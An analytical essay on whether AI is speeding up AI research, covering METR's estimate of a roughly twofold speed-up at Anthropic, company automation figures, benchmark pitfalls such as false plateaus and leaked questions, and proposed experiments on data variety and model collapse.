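Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI, but considers that number very uncertain.

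The estimated speedup depends on the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

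Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. Anthropic's best score rose from 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 146.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, or about 13 points a year. By June 2026 it was 162.5, a rise of about 22 points a year, or 1.7 times the earlier pace. But Claude Opus 5, released about six weeks later, scored 161.6, and ending the comparison there gives 18 points a year, or 1.4 times the earlier pace. The scores therefore support the claim that Anthropic sped up, but much of the apparent size of the speedup comes from which model is used as the end point.

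Estimates of the speed-up also depend on whether unreleased models are included. Infobae reports that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer internal models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks one could still argue from the public models alone that there was a single jump in otherwise steady progress, but that this argument doesn't hold up once the internal models are included.

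METR names several weaknesses of its own estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in broader skills, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

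METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. A loss of varied data might also take much longer than a year to build up.

### What a twofold speed-up implies

AI could double the speed of progress without causing self-sustaining acceleration. If the strength of the feedback loop is 0.56, as estimated earlier, progress would eventually be 2.3 times as fast as without AI's help, and would stay at that speed as long as compute and staff kept growing at the same rate.

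In general, a loop of strength *s* below 1 eventually multiplies the speed of progress by 1/(1 − *s*):

| Loop strength | Eventual speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.23 | 1.3 times |
| 0.47 | 1.9 times |
| 0.67 | 3 times |
| 1 or more | No limit in the formula |

If the speed-up at Anthropic has already levelled off, and if AI gave little help in the earlier period, all of METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times fits a loop weaker than 1. But a loop stronger than 1 would also pass through a twofold speed-up on its way to a larger one, so comparing only two periods can't distinguish the two cases.

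Repeating METR's assessment every six months would help tell compounding from a plateau. If the speed-up stayed close to 2, that would suggest the feedback loop's strength is below 1. A rise to 4 and then 8 would be hard to explain with a loop that weak. A moderate rise would be ambiguous, because a loop that strengthens from 0.5 to 0.75 raises the eventual speed-up from 2 to 4 without becoming self-sustaining.

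METR's finding is evidence of compounding in the ordinary sense, because earlier models seem to have sped up later gains. It does not show that progress would keep accelerating if Anthropic stopped adding chips and staff.

### How much of the research AI does

Companies also publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that AI wrote over 80 percent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Cunningham and colleagues add that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

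All these figures come from the company and measure activity, which can grow much faster than progress. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest went no faster, the whole would take 74 percent as long, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. Most of the twofold speed-up would therefore have to come from AI helping people with the remaining work. METR's interviews support this, since Anthropic staff said that AI mostly assists researchers and contributes less by working alone.

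The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. If the estimates were right, the company's much smaller speed-up would mean that something other than staff time, such as compute for experiments, was limiting progress.

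Research tasks with a known answer are a better test of what the models can do. Citing the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Cunningham and colleagues report that the models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but solved few of the complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues note that even GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. The companies ran these tests themselves, though they had little reason to exaggerate the failures.

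People outside the companies have judged some AI-run research too. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Si and others in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones, and a 2026 study by Trehan and Chopra that found weaknesses in the models' judgement and execution. These studies test whether AI can do research at all. Measuring feedback would also require knowing how much more a better model achieves than the one before it.

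### False plateaus and false accelerations

A single benchmark can give both wrong impressions in turn. Suppose a model's capability rises by exactly one unit a year and *a* in the scoring formula is 1. If the benchmark is far too hard at first, the scores are:

| Year | Score | Gain over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | |
| 1 | 5% | 3 points |
| 2 | 12% | 7 points |
| 3 | 27% | 15 points |
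| 4 | 50% | 23 points |
| 5 | 73% | 23 points |
| 6 | 88% | 15 points |
| 7 | 95% | 7 points |
| 8 | 98% | 3 points |

Progress would appear to be accelerating if we saw only the first four years, and running out if we saw only the last four. The ECI reduces this problem by linking easy benchmarks to harder ones, but it needs a supply of hard benchmarks that models have begun to succeed on. Ho and colleagues warn that the difficulty of the newest benchmarks is uncertain and probably overestimated, because few models have done well on them.

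Flawed benchmark questions can also make progress appear to plateau. If a tenth of the answer key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90 percent. Researchers could mistake this for a limit on ability unless they check the questions that every model fails.

Gaps between releases can also look like a plateau. In Epoch AI's table, no model released after Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 had beaten its score by mid-August, while the trend line had risen by 2.5 points. The record was still well within the range of normal variation.

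Leaked questions have the opposite effect. Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of a benchmark's questions, and the answers to 30 percent of the questions then appear in its training data. If it memorises them, its score rises to 72 percent with no gain in ability. Writing new questions after training ends avoids the problem, at least until the next model is trained.

Developers can also concentrate on skills that benchmarks measure. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than expected from their overall capability on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and lower than expected on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. If an index contains many programming tests, a company that shifts its efforts towards programming will appear to make faster progress, even if it makes less progress elsewhere.

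### Tests that would separate the explanations

Better tests would hold some causes of progress fixed and change the others. The first two tests below measure whether progress helps produce further progress. The other four measure whether losing variety in training data does lasting harm, which could slow progress even if that feedback were strong.

| Test | Expected if gains continue or compound | Expected if gains run out | Closest evidence described so far |
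|---|---|---|---|
| Progress with compute and staff held fixed | Growth rate holds steady or rises | Yearly gains shrink towards zero | AI agents levelled off in METR's NanoGPT experiment, while people's returns fell much more slowly |
| Extra research effort per ECI point | Rises, and passes about 15% for self-sustaining acceleration | Stays low or falls | Survey answers imply 2–9% |
| One recipe trained on web crawls from before and after 2022 | Newer text is as good, including on rare cases | Newer text is worse, and the gap grows with scale | Patel and Han compared data from 2019 to 2025, but filtering changed too |
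| Rare knowledge across generations of models | Rare facts improve along with common ones | Common facts improve while rare ones stall | Kandpal and colleagues tested models from 2022 or earlier |
| Slope of scaling laws on newer text | Same slope | Flatter slope | Dohmatob and colleagues derived flatter slopes and tested them on arithmetic |
| Matched training runs with less variety | Gap stays constant or closes with scale | Gap widens with scale | *A Diversity Diet* compared French models, and other studies used artificial tasks |

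The column on gains running out describes strong results. A milder result could mean slower growth without a plateau. For instance, research effort could rise by only 5 percent per ECI point while growing compute kept progress going for years.

Companies could run the first two tests themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, perhaps with AI agents in place of people to reduce the cost. They also propose a trial to measure how much productivity rises with capability. A company might randomly assign teams an older or a newer model, with the same chips and deadlines. If the newer model scored 5 points higher on the ECI, its teams would be twice as productive if each point raised productivity by 15 percent, 1.5 times as productive at 9 percent, and 1.16 times as productive at 3 percent.

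Such a trial would have to last long enough for teams to finish real projects, and it should measure how much the resulting models improve rather than how much code is written or how many experiments are run. Otherwise it would have the same weakness as the companies' automation figures.

### Comparing old and new text

Web crawls from before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 are hard to compare fairly because several things changed. Newer crawls contain more AI-written text, but they also contain newer facts, and more publishers now block crawlers. A developer could train the same model on equal amounts of text from each period, cleaned with the same filter. If the newer text gave worse results, the developer could do a third run without the newer pages flagged as AI-written. If the results then recovered, that would point to the AI text as the cause. Otherwise, it would point to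 changes in what people write or what crawlers can reach. A partial recovery would be hard to interpret because detectors make mistakes.

The choice of test questions matters as much. Questions about events after 2022 favour the newer text, and predicting old web pages favours the older text. Questions about rare facts that have not changed, such as the birthplace of a minor medieval poet, would be fairer.

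Researchers could ask successive generations of models the same questions, without letting them search the web. They would sort the questions by how many documents in an old collection mention the relevant fact, as Kandpal and colleagues did. A larger model should remember more rare facts even if its training data had become less varied, so rising scores alone would not rule out a loss of variety. Comparing scores on rare and common facts is more informative, provided the questions on common facts are still hard enough to leave room for improvement.

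A test at one model size could easily miss the damage from less varied training text. Suppose such text lowered *β*, the scaling law's exponent for data, from about 0.37 to 0.30, but gave the same results as varied text in a small run. After a thousandfold increase in text, the part of the error due to limited text would fall to 8 percent of its starting value with varied text and 13 percent with less varied text. Halving that part of the error would then take 6.7 times as much varied text, or 10 times as much of the less varied text.

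To test the effect of variety, the two training sets should contain equal amounts of text of similar quality on similar subjects, and differ only in how many distinct facts, sources or situations they cover. This comparison should also be run at several sizes, because a loss of rare cases may show up only at larger ones, as it did for the bird learner.

### A better collapse experiment

Model-collapse experiments can show which procedures lose rare cases, but most train the same kind of model in every generation, so they can't show whether better models and methods would make up for the loss.

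A better design would let three things change between generations, as they do in practice: each new model would be larger or use a better recipe, an outside check would remove faulty synthetic text, and people would supply some new writing. Switching each on or off gives eight chains of models. Each chain would need a comparison chain with the same models and the same amount of text, all written by people.

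Researchers would then track the gap between each chain and its comparison, separately for common and rare cases. On a scale such as the ECI, a constant gap would indicate a one-time setback, while a widening gap would indicate a lower growth rate. If rare skills stalled in a chain but not in its comparison, that would indicate a ceiling, at least under those conditions.

The practical difficulty is finding new human text for the comparison chains. Text from before late 2022 is the safest choice, but it doesn't cover later events. Researchers could release this older text one year at a time, so that each generation received writing that was new to it and almost certainly human.
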